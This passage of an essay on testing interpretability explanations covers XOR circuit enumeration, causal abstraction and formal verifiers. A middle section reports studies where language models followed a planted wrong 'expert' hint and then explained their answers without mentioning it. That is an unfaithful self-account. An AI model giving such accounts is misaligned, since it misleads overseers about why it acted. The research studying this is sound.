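The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations, which fall into six groups of four. The interpretations in a group divide every neuron's activations at the same point and differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination that no input produces. For example, one neuron carries "not both inputs are on" and another carries "neither input is on". No input makes the second true and the first false, so a later gate that computes "not both, or neither" gives the same result on every input as one that just copies "not both". A researcher could tell the two gates apart by exchanging activations to force the missing combination.

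The six groups do differ about what happens on ordinary inputs. One neuron carries "not both" if we divide its activations at −0.003, and "neither" if at 0.321. Its activation evidently falls as more inputs are on. "This neuron carries the number of inputs that are on" would explain both readings, but the search allowed only two-valued variables, so it could not find this explanation.

If the first network's 45,543 interpretations also come in groups of four, they reduce to about 11,000, which is still far too many. Some of them are compatible, depending on what one claims. The researchers checked that each of the 85 perfect circuits computes XOR by itself, so we can accept that claim for all of them. But at most one of them can be the circuit by which the network computes XOR.

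Researchers who write about "the circuit" for a task usually mean the stronger claim, and passing these tests is not enough to justify it. If it were, we would have to accept every explanation that passes, but these explanations are incompatible, so they can't all be true. We also can't reject them all, since one may be right. We should therefore suspend judgement on each until a test separates it from its rivals.

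This agrees with Popper's view that many theories always fit a given set of observations. A physicist can rarely list the rival theories, but for these small networks the rival explanations are listed, and some of them predict different results for experiments that take less than a second.

### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free

The searches above assign each variable to particular neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many, so researchers often describe a layer in new coordinates before exchanging values. In the worked example, they could replace a₁ and a₂ with their sum and difference, and the sum would carry OR. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into an equally long list of coordinates. The researcher computes φ(h), replaces some coordinates with their values from a source input, and uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into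 activations. If some map makes the network respond to these exchanges as the algorithm does, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, though the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, every algorithm that solves the network's task is a causal abstraction of it, under five assumptions:

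- The inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer lead to that answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

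The proof works because each layer's activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them and run the algorithm itself, so the network only supplies a distinct code for each input. The map writes the value of the required variable into one coordinate and everything else into the spare one. After an exchange, it only has to produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

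The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second one almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some networks have answers that no activations will produce, but this seems to be rare in practice.

Their experiments suggest that a computer can often find such maps, even where the fifth assumption fails. The researchers gave Pythia, a family of open language models, the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes a sentence about two people with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task even after full training.

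The claim "some map makes this algorithm a causal abstraction of the network" is existential, and under the five assumptions it is true of every algorithm for the task. Nothing we could observe inside such a network would contradict it, so it has no potential falsifiers. Failing to find a map does not count against it either. In another task, Sutter and colleagues proposed that a small network first copies one of its inputs, and the IIA stayed near 50 per cent whatever map they used. They did not reject the algorithm, and further experiments suggested that their non-linear map had been too small. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it shows how easily a bad result can be explained without giving up the claim.

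The claim becomes testable when a researcher limits the maps in advance and scores the chosen one on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned the particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Untrained models are another useful control, as they were for heatmaps.

Limiting the maps to linear ones also helps. On the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. But there is evidence that networks store some things non-linearly, and a linear map may miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They lean towards linear maps for this task but admit that they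 cannot justify the preference formally.

### Stricter tests

One could object that the tests behind these results were too easy. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, properly applied, requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also recommend judging explanations by several criteria at once.

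Both perfect explanations in the worked example leave out one neuron. If OR is in a₂ and AND is in a₃, then a₁ should be unnecessary, but deleting a₁ gives a circuit error of 0.5. The explanation therefore passes the algorithm-first test but fails the circuit-first test.

It also fails if we exchange both variables together, as causal scrubbing does. If the base has one input on and we give a₂ and a₃ their activations from the input (0, 0), then OR and AND are both false and the output should be 0. But a₁ is still 1, so the score is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the network outputs 1. The rival explanation, with OR in a₁, fails in the same way. The explanation that a₁ and a₂ carry OR together passes every such exchange.

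Neither failure depends on the particular numbers. The double exchange gives a₁ the value it has when one input is on, and gives the other two neurons the values they have when neither input is on. Exchanging a₁ alone, starting from (0, 0), produces the same state, and there the rival explanation requires an output of 1. So in any layer with just three neurons, two explanations that differ in this way can't both pass the single and double exchanges. If both have a perfect IIA, both are false as complete accounts.

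Stricter tests can therefore turn some suspended judgements into rejections, but they do not guarantee that exactly one explanation will survive. The number of possible joint exchanges also grows quickly with the number of variables, so a researcher with a large network has to sample them.

### Keeping several explanations

A pragmatist might reply that we don't need a single explanation, as long as the ones we have let us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a falling stone in different terms but give the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient.

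The comparison fits best when two interpretations predict the same output after every possible intervention, since choosing between them would then hardly matter. But "OR is in a₁" and "OR is in a₂" would lead an engineer to different conclusions about which neuron she can safely delete. The pragmatic reply works only for a stated purpose, and only if the rival explanations agree on everything that matters for it. If she only wants to predict the output of an XOR network, she can use any of the thousands of explanations, although she could also look up the output in a four-row table.

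### Stating what the evidence assumes

Another response, from May 2026, is to make researchers write down what their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data single out that cause. They ask researchers who make causal claims about networks to:

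1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what follows if the key assumptions fail.

They summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". A high IIA, for example, validates an alignment, but the search may have found a spurious one. Méloux and colleagues' results support this distinction, since all their perfect mappings have the same IIA.

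Lin and Liu also looked at ten well-known papers on the inner workings of networks. None had a section on identification assumptions, and eight wholly or partly substituted a score of this kind. They chose this small sample deliberately, and only one person coded it. They report the same absence in 30 more papers, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section.

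Disclosing assumptions would show researchers where to look for better explanations, though it would not by itself rule any out. A list of assumptions for the XOR networks would include "every variable has two values". A reader might well ask what happens with three, and so arrive at the neuron that seems to count its inputs. Listing the assumptions also makes Duhem's problem more manageable, because after a failed prediction the researcher already knows what else might be false.

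### Faithful explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation of a network's inner workings to concern the network itself and not the larger software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace the steps from cause to effect, and be falsifiable.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A table listing XOR's output for each of its four inputs is behaviourally faithful to every network that computes XOR, but it doesn't explain how any of them does so.

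The stronger standard rules out the table but doesn't settle which of the surviving explanations to accept, because their steps also match the activations once we choose where to divide "true" from "false". Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a single ideal explanation, written in terms of the structures the model has learned. The enumeration does not refute this. The XOR network may well have one true explanation, but knowing that doesn't help anyone identify it among the thousands that the tests can't distinguish from it.

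### Does simplicity decide?

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer further grounds for choice. They collect properties that they take to be signs of truth, which they call explanatory virtues. These include accuracy, success on new data, accounting for many observations at once, and simplicity. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. For an explanation E, they define

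hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this value. The perfect explanations of an XOR network all give the observed results probability 1, and log 1 is 0, so only their complexity can separate them.

Méloux and colleagues argue that simplicity cannot single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is enough reason to dismiss a different account. We can check this claim on the XOR network for which they list every mapping. They tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

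| Formula | Mappings that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | 2 |
| ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∧ (A ∨ B) | 4 |
| ¬(((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) | 4 |

The two short formulas are the same algorithm. "Not (X or Y)" means "not X and not Y", so the formulas differ only in whether a neuron's high activation stands for "true" or "false". The two long formulas are equivalent in the same way. This reduces the four algorithms to two and the twelve explanations to six. The long algorithm computes XOR and then combines the result with A ∨ B, which doesn't change it. The short algorithm is simpler by any reasonable measure.

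The short algorithm still fits in two places. AND is always in the same one of the first hidden layer's three neurons, but OR can be in either of the other two, as in the worked example. The two explanations have the same formula and use the same number of neurons, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. By the argument about double exchanges, both are false as complete accounts of that layer.

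Choosing the simplest explanation may even mean choosing a wrong one. In the worked example, the explanation that passed the double exchanges uses two neurons for OR, while each refuted explanation uses one. Someone who counted neurons would therefore have preferred the refuted explanations, though someone who counted directions would not, because the sum a₁ + a₂ is a single direction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They call the choice of measure an open question. The measures can rank explanations differently, and it is often unclear what counts as one thing. Simplicity is a good reason to test the short formula before the long one, but only an experiment can reject either.

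## Whether a language model's account of its answer uses the real cause

The explanations so far came from researchers or their tools, but people can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. The model writes this explanation in a new computation, after the answer is already in the text, and that computation may not use whatever produced the answer. The model might make up a plausible reason from the question and answer alone. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) looked inside four small open models for a connection between the explanation and the real cause of the answer, using a case where that cause was known.

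### A cause that the explanations leave out

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Each model answered every question twice, once unchanged and once with the added sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. In a fourth, which Eftekharizadeh added later, the rate rose by 30 points.

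Each model then continued the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three models each attributed the answer to the expert in under 2 per cent of cases, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 6.4 per cent. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7 per cent of cases) than when it had followed it (3.1 per cent). The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

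We can therefore reject the claim that these short explanations usually name the main cause of the answer. But a model may still have used the cue when writing its explanation, because a cue can affect the wording without being mentioned. Reading more explanations would not show whether it did, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations.

### Counting only the excess over a control

The tests compare two prompts with the same question and the same stated answer, X. In one the expert recommends X, and in the other the expert recommends a different wrong option, X′. Let p and p′ be the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation under the two prompts, and let p* be its probabilities under the first prompt after an intervention on its activations. The effect of the intervention is

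Δ = Σ(p* − p)u / Σ(p′ − p)u, with u = log p′ − log p,

where the sums run over all possible words. If only two words were possible, and changing the cue raised the probability of one of them by 10 points while the intervention raised it by 1 point, Δ would be 0.1. A value of 1 means that the intervention had as much effect as changing the expert's recommendation.

A positive Δ is not enough, because an intervention can disturb the explanation for reasons unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh therefore repeats each intervention in a form that keeps as much as possible the same but removes the information about which option the expert named. Only the excess counts as evidence:

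specific effect = Δ(cue intervention) − Δ(control intervention).

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information, and each needs its own control.

| Evidence | Encouraging result | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
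| Transport | Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation disturbs the network | Activations copied from a run with a different cue |
| Recovery | A direction in the activations shows which option the expert named | The information is there but the explanation doesn't use it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a random direction |

Eftekharizadeh first checked that the attribution method could find a known effect. Under a different kind of cue, 24 of one model's 476 components carried 91 per cent of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on a separate set, where the rule required at least 2. The top components still carried more of the effect than the random ones, so this failure mainly means that the measurement was too imprecise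 to support the claim.

The transport test found almost no effect that depended on the cue. Activations copied from the answering run had an effect of 0.194, which is large on this scale, but activations from a run with the other cue had an effect of 0.189. Half the sum of the two numbers, 0.192, is the generic effect, and half the difference, −0.0025, is the part that depended on the cue. The copied activations had landed on the wrong words because the two texts were not aligned.

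After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the cue-specific effect was −0.0009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.020 to 0.011. The paper's main text describes the remaining generic effect as clearly nonzero, but the interval in its appendix, from −0.050 to 0.035, includes zero. In another control, the expert recommended an option that did not exist. Copying activations from this control had a generic effect about ten times as large, but still no detectable cue-specific effect. A change in the explanation is therefore poor evidence that the copied activations carried the cue.

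### A direction with an R² of 0.95

For the recovery test, Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations at the last token of the question as

h = α(question) + β(option named by the expert) + error.

For each question, subtracting the activations for one cue from those for the other removes α. The differences from many questions then give an estimate of β for each option, and the direction v from X to X′ is β(X′) − β(X), scaled to length 1. On questions left out of the fit, the estimates accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the differences (R² of 0.94 to 0.97). The activations therefore contain information about the cue, as expected, since the expert's sentence is in the prompt.

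To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations along v in two ways. Erasing removes the part of h along v, which leaves h − (h·v)v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), erasing gives (0, 4). Replacing sets h·v to its value under the other cue.

Both edits also had to beat two controls. The scrambled control randomly reassigned the option letters separately for each training question and repeated the whole fit. The other was a random direction drawn to match the usual spread of the activations. To pass, a result needed a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero and an upper bound below 50 per cent on the control's share of the effect. The control's own effect also had to lie within 10 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

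The table gives effects as percentages of the effect of changing the cue. Bold marks those whose interval excludes zero.

| Model | R² | Erasing | Replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00% | **0.01%** | Tiny effect, fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | **0.28%** | 0.00% | Scrambled labels reproduce most of it, fails |
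| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06% | **0.05%** | Passes on replacing |

Erasing in Llama-3.2-3B was the strongest apparent success, but the scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of its effect with edits of about the same size. The effect was clearly larger than the random direction's in all three runs of the controls, so a researcher with only the random-direction control would have reported that the explanation uses the cue.

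The result fails because of the additional rule about the control's share, but two of the three runs are still slight evidence of causal access, which Eftekharizadeh defines as an effect larger than the control's. Subtracting the scrambled control's effect leaves an excess of 0.07 to 0.11 per cent, and the excess was distinguishable from zero in those two runs.

Scrambling the labels may also leave some of the cue in the control. The scrambled fit still uses the real differences between activations under different cues, and only mixes up which options they belong to. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing the cue moved the activations about 36 to 39 per cent as far along the scrambled directions as along the cue direction, compared with only 8 to 9 per cent along random directions. Erasing a scrambled direction therefore probably removes some information about the cue. If so, the failed control counts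 against the claim that the explanation depends on the difference between these two particular options, but the explanation may still respond to the cue in some broader way.

### The result that passed

In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing met every part of the rule in all three runs. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of the effect, and the random ones at most 4 per cent.

However, the edits differed in size, because scaling two directions to length 1 doesn't make the edits along them equal. If h is (3, 4), erasing along (1, 0) removes 3 and erasing along (0, 1) removes 4. In the test that passed, the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as the edit along the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, edits of the cue's size along the scrambled directions would have reproduced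 roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the cue's effect, and the result would probably have failed the test.

This imbalance is hard to avoid. The size of a replacement edit is the distance the activations move along the direction when the cue changes, and that distance should be largest along the direction that best encodes the cue. Eftekharizadeh suggests a separate study could make the edits equal in size.

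Another problem with comparing the cues is that the answer under discussion is always X, so an expert who recommends X′ also disagrees with the answer. The explanation might change because of that disagreement, regardless of which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both alternative explanations and leaves the rule unchanged. We should suspend judgement about this model too, since passing the rule has not ruled out either alternative.

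### Why the rules came before the data

A researcher who can keep changing the method will eventually get a positive result, even if only by chance. If twenty independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Eftekharizadeh therefore used 202 questions to develop the methods and 298 to check the design, and drew the final test questions from the other 1,616. The methods, controls and pass marks were fixed before anyone looked at the results on the final questions.

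The development questions led to changes. The first version of the recovery test assumed that a single direction could represent the cue, which cannot work well when the expert may name any of up to seven options. That version failed a check made before any intervention and was replaced by one with a separate β for each option. No replacement was allowed after a failure on the final questions.

In the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent on the 298 checking questions, with an interval that excluded zero, and neither control had a detectable effect. Someone who stopped there would have reported a discovery, but on the final questions the effect was −0.06 per cent, with an interval that included zero.

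Two of the rules had weaknesses, however. One required the layer to be the one where the cue was easiest to recover, so that nobody could choose it for its effect on the explanation. This led to layers 2 and 3, close to the words of the prompt, where a model is likely to store the cue literally whether or not it uses it there. The other limited the control's own effect to 10 per cent. Like some of McCann's thresholds, this limit was almost certain to be met, because no average effect in the final tests reached even 1 per cent.

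### "Not established"

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the models' use of the cue in their explanations is "not established". The hypothesis that some pathway carries the cue into the explanation is an existential claim. One sound demonstration in a model would verify it for that model, but failed tests of particular pathways cannot refute it. These tests would miss information spread over several tokens or stored non-linearly. The expert's sentence also stays in the prompt, so the cue is still available to the model after an edit at a single token.

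The opposite claim, that no pathway carries the cue into the explanation, is universal, so one demonstrated pathway would refute it. The failed tests corroborate it only weakly because they covered few of the possible pathways.

Eftekharizadeh's rule reflects this asymmetry. In terms of the three-way tests described earlier, a pass can contribute to accepting the hypothesis, and every failure leaves it undecided. No result leads to rejection, which is correct for an existential claim but means that the experiment did not put this hypothesis at risk of refutation.

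The weakest version of the hypothesis, that the explanation depends on more than the answer, is close to trivial. Changing the expert's recommendation while keeping the answer fixed slightly alters the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, but almost any change of wording might do the same. The interesting hypothesis is that which cue the model was given affects the explanation, and does so through the activations that produced the answer.

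A refutable version of the claim has to name the pathway and the size of the effect. One example is that in Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the recovered direction at the last token of the question in layer 2 has at least 1 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. The measured effect was 0.28 per cent, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The whole interval is below 1 per cent, so we should reject this claim.

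*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether models can report their internal states. In earlier work, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. The researchers computed these labels using a direction fitted to the sentences' original labels. When Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the original labels before fitting the direction, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The models may therefore have succeeded in the earlier work by using the meaning of the sentences, which had matched the labels. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they explicitly do not conclude that the models lack it.

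Another experiment suggests where a pathway from a cue to an explanation might lie. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models stories about moral conflicts and suggested that the author was in the wrong. In 500 responses each, one model acknowledged the suggestion at least 4 times and the other 113 times. Activations at the question and at filler tokens, such as spaces and punctuation, carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence on the written reasoning. Eftekharizadeh's single-token edits would have missed a pathway spread across these tokens. But the models wrote this reasoning before they answered, and the experiment compared a suggestion with no suggestion, so the result does not show that an explanation written after the answer depends on which cue the model was given.

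### Do stated reasons help to predict a model?

Other researchers test stated reasons by what they predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each judgement. Other models then predicted the judgement on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

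(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

The control replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These explanations did nearly as well. The score for the GPT-5 models was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones. Across five families of models, the score was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with a model's own explanations. By the rule that only this excess counts, the explanations do seem to reveal something about the model that gave them, but most of their predictive value comes from reasons that another model could have supplied. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

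Some stated reasons are specific enough to test directly. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between short profiles and stated which fact a rejected one lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with that fact and asked again. In one of three designs, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The same irrelevant sentence helped a candidate more if the model had named that candidate than if it had not. This was the clearest effect in the study, and it had nothing to do with the stated reason. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

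Model size may matter. Eftekharizadeh's largest model had 8 billion weights. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, measured by whether the edits a model proposed to a text changed its answer. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

Training can improve a model's reports. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. Its accuracy rose from at most 18 per cent to about 88 per cent. The training examples described the model's original behaviour, but that behaviour shifted somewhat during training. When the old and new behaviour differed and the model's report matched one of them, it matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time.

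Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts and measured how far each change moved the answer and the report. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.20 before training. When they trained without a penalty for changing the model's answers, the correlation was only 0.53. Evidence of this kind could verify the existential claim, at least for a trained model. But some of the correlation could come from activations that affect any output, and comparing with the model before training only partly controls for this. When Guo and colleagues looked at the answer without the hint, the effects were correlated when activations were copied in one direction but not the other, and they could not explain why. We can accept for now that the trained model's reports track its behaviour on this task, but testing whether they draw on the same computation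 requires a control that removes the identity of the copied information.

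## Explanations of single predictions checked by a prover

Some claims about a single prediction are exact enough for a computer to prove. An earlier example was the claim that the pixels around a cat's ears fixed the label "cat", whatever the rest of the picture shows. This claim covers too many pictures to check one by one, but a program with access to the classifier's weights can try to deduce the claim from them or find a picture that contradicts it.

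### Sufficient features

A set S of features is sufficient for a prediction if every permitted change to the other features leaves the prediction the same. Take a classifier with three on-off inputs that computes

f = (a AND b) OR c,

and the input (1, 1, 0), for which f is 1. The set {a, b} is sufficient. With a and b fixed at 1, only c can vary, and f(1, 1, 0) and f(1, 1, 1) are both 1, which completes the proof. The set {a} is not sufficient, because (1, 0, 0) has the same a and gives 0. Nor is {b}, because (0, 1, 0) gives 0. The explanation {a, b} is therefore minimal, meaning that neither feature can be dropped.

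For a classifier f, an input v and a limit ε on how far the input may move, the general claim is

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(v).

The set of all features trivially satisfies this condition. A smaller S leaves more features free to vary, so it rules out more and is the better explanation by Popper's standard.

The limit ε can change which explanation is correct. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. On the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1. If the features can take any value, all three belong in the explanation, because a large enough x₂ or x₃ changes the output even when x₁ stays at 1. If the changes can add up to at most 1 (ε = 1), {x₁} is sufficient, because with x₁ fixed, x₂ + x₃ is at most 3, which is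 below 4.

### Found, proved impossible, or unknown

A verifier is a program that checks such claims. It looks for a counterexample by starting from a permitted input and repeatedly changing the free features in the direction that lowers the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin falls below zero, the verifier has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

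To prove that no counterexample exists, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for all permitted inputs at once. If this bound is above zero, the claim is true. Fast methods get their bounds by over-approximation, which means that they allow for some combinations of activations that no input can produce. Suppose the margin is

max(0, x) − x + 0.5,

where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The margin is never below 0.5. But a program that bounds each term separately finds that max(0, x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so its lower bound is −0.5. That bound would require x to be 1 while max(0, x) is 0. The claim is true, but this method can neither prove it nor find a counterexample, so the answer is "unknown".

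A slower verifier splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the unit outputs x, the two terms cancel, and the margin is 0.5. If x is negative, the unit outputs 0 and the margin is above 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the claim. But n units whose inputs could have either sign can require 2ⁿ cases, so in practice verifiers have a time limit and return "unknown" if they reach it.

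A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can also prove every true claim. Over-approximation is sound but incomplete, and splitting into cases is complete only if there is no time limit. If the verifier finds a counterexample, we should reject the claim. If it finds a proof, we can accept the claim permanently for all permitted inputs, unless the verifier has a bug. If it returns "unknown", we should suspend judgement, as in the statistical tests, but here we need more computing time rather than more data.

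### Counterexamples to LIME and Anchors

A verifier can test explanations from other methods. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input and reports which features have the most weight in that model. Anchors looks for a few feature values that almost always preserve the prediction. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) treated both kinds of explanation as claims that the chosen feature values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and used a solver to search for counterexamples.

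Their classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score for each class. In a toy version that sorts animals, each of the seven classes has one tree that tests one feature. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

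The solver then repaired the explanation to "no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail". We can check by hand that, with these six values fixed, the other six classes score at most −0.0537, while "reptile" scores at least −0.0445, whatever the remaining features are. The explanation leaves out venom, the only feature that raises the reptile score, because "reptile" has the highest score with or without it.

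The table shows how often the solver refuted the explanations for larger models, with 50 trees per class.

| Dataset | Predictions explained | LIME refuted | Anchors refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Bad loans (lending) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (compas) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Credit risk (german) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

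Checking was fast, taking between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per explanation on average. The test is also strict, because a single counterexample among billions of possible records refutes an explanation just as failing half the time does, even though Anchors is only meant to find conditions that are almost sufficient. The results justify rejecting most of these explanations as strict claims, but they do not show how often the explanations mislead people.

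Some of the counterexamples may also be records that could never occur, such as a married person listed as never married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes tests of LIME, Anchors and SHAP with and without background knowledge about which inputs can occur. Without that knowledge, the explanations were again mostly incorrect. Excluding impossible inputs leaves the toad as a counterexample but may remove others. It cannot add any, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on the share of explanations that fail for some realistic input.

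### Explanations and counterexamples determine each other

Also in 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that every explanation of a prediction conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. Here an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. If some pair did not conflict, an input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different outputs.

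For f = (a AND b) OR c, two explanations guarantee the output 1: "a = 1 and b = 1", and "c = 1". Two counterexamples guarantee 0: "a = 0 and c = 0", and "b = 0 and c = 0". Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample, as the theorem requires. Someone with only the complete list of counterexamples could recover the explanations by finding the minimal sets of values that conflict with every counterexample.

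An adversarial example is a small change to an input that alters the prediction. A researcher can get one from this list by taking the counterexample closest to the input and keeping the features it does not include unchanged.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) separately lists a related result for single predictions. On the input (1, 1, 1), changing a and c, or b and c, changes f to 0, and changing fewer features is not enough. A sufficient explanation must fix at least one feature from each of these sets, since otherwise the features left free could change the output. The minimal sets that do this are {c} and {a, b}, which are exactly the minimal explanations of this prediction. Both are provably correct, so a proof of sufficiency does not show that an explanation is the only one.

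Huang and Marques-Silva proved that this duality still holds when ε limits the changes. They also showed how to build an explanation with any suitable tool for finding adversarial examples, using at most one search per feature. The tool must be able to establish that no adversarial example exists, because failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none.

### VeriX

Most earlier provers could produce explanations only for very small neural networks. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, extended the approach to image classifiers by repeatedly calling an existing verifier. Their program, VeriX, goes through the pixels one at a time and checks whether the prediction can change when that pixel varies together with all the pixels already found irrelevant. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, the pixel is also marked irrelevant. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation,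 usually with a counterexample.

On f and the input (1, 1, 1), this procedure gives {c} if it tries a first, then b, then c, and {a, b} if it starts with c. Both sets are minimal, but {c} is smaller. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's score least when altered alone. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, its explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one.

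The digit network had only 20 hidden units, and each explanation took about three minutes with ε at 5 per cent of the brightness range. For a slightly larger network that recognised traffic signs, the explanations averaged 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes, although ε was only 0.5 per cent. With a fast, incomplete verifier, the digit explanations took under two minutes but grew to 331 pixels, because a pixel stays in the explanation when the verifier cannot decide whether it can be left out. Such an explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Even the fast verifier took almost two and a half hours per image on a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 units.

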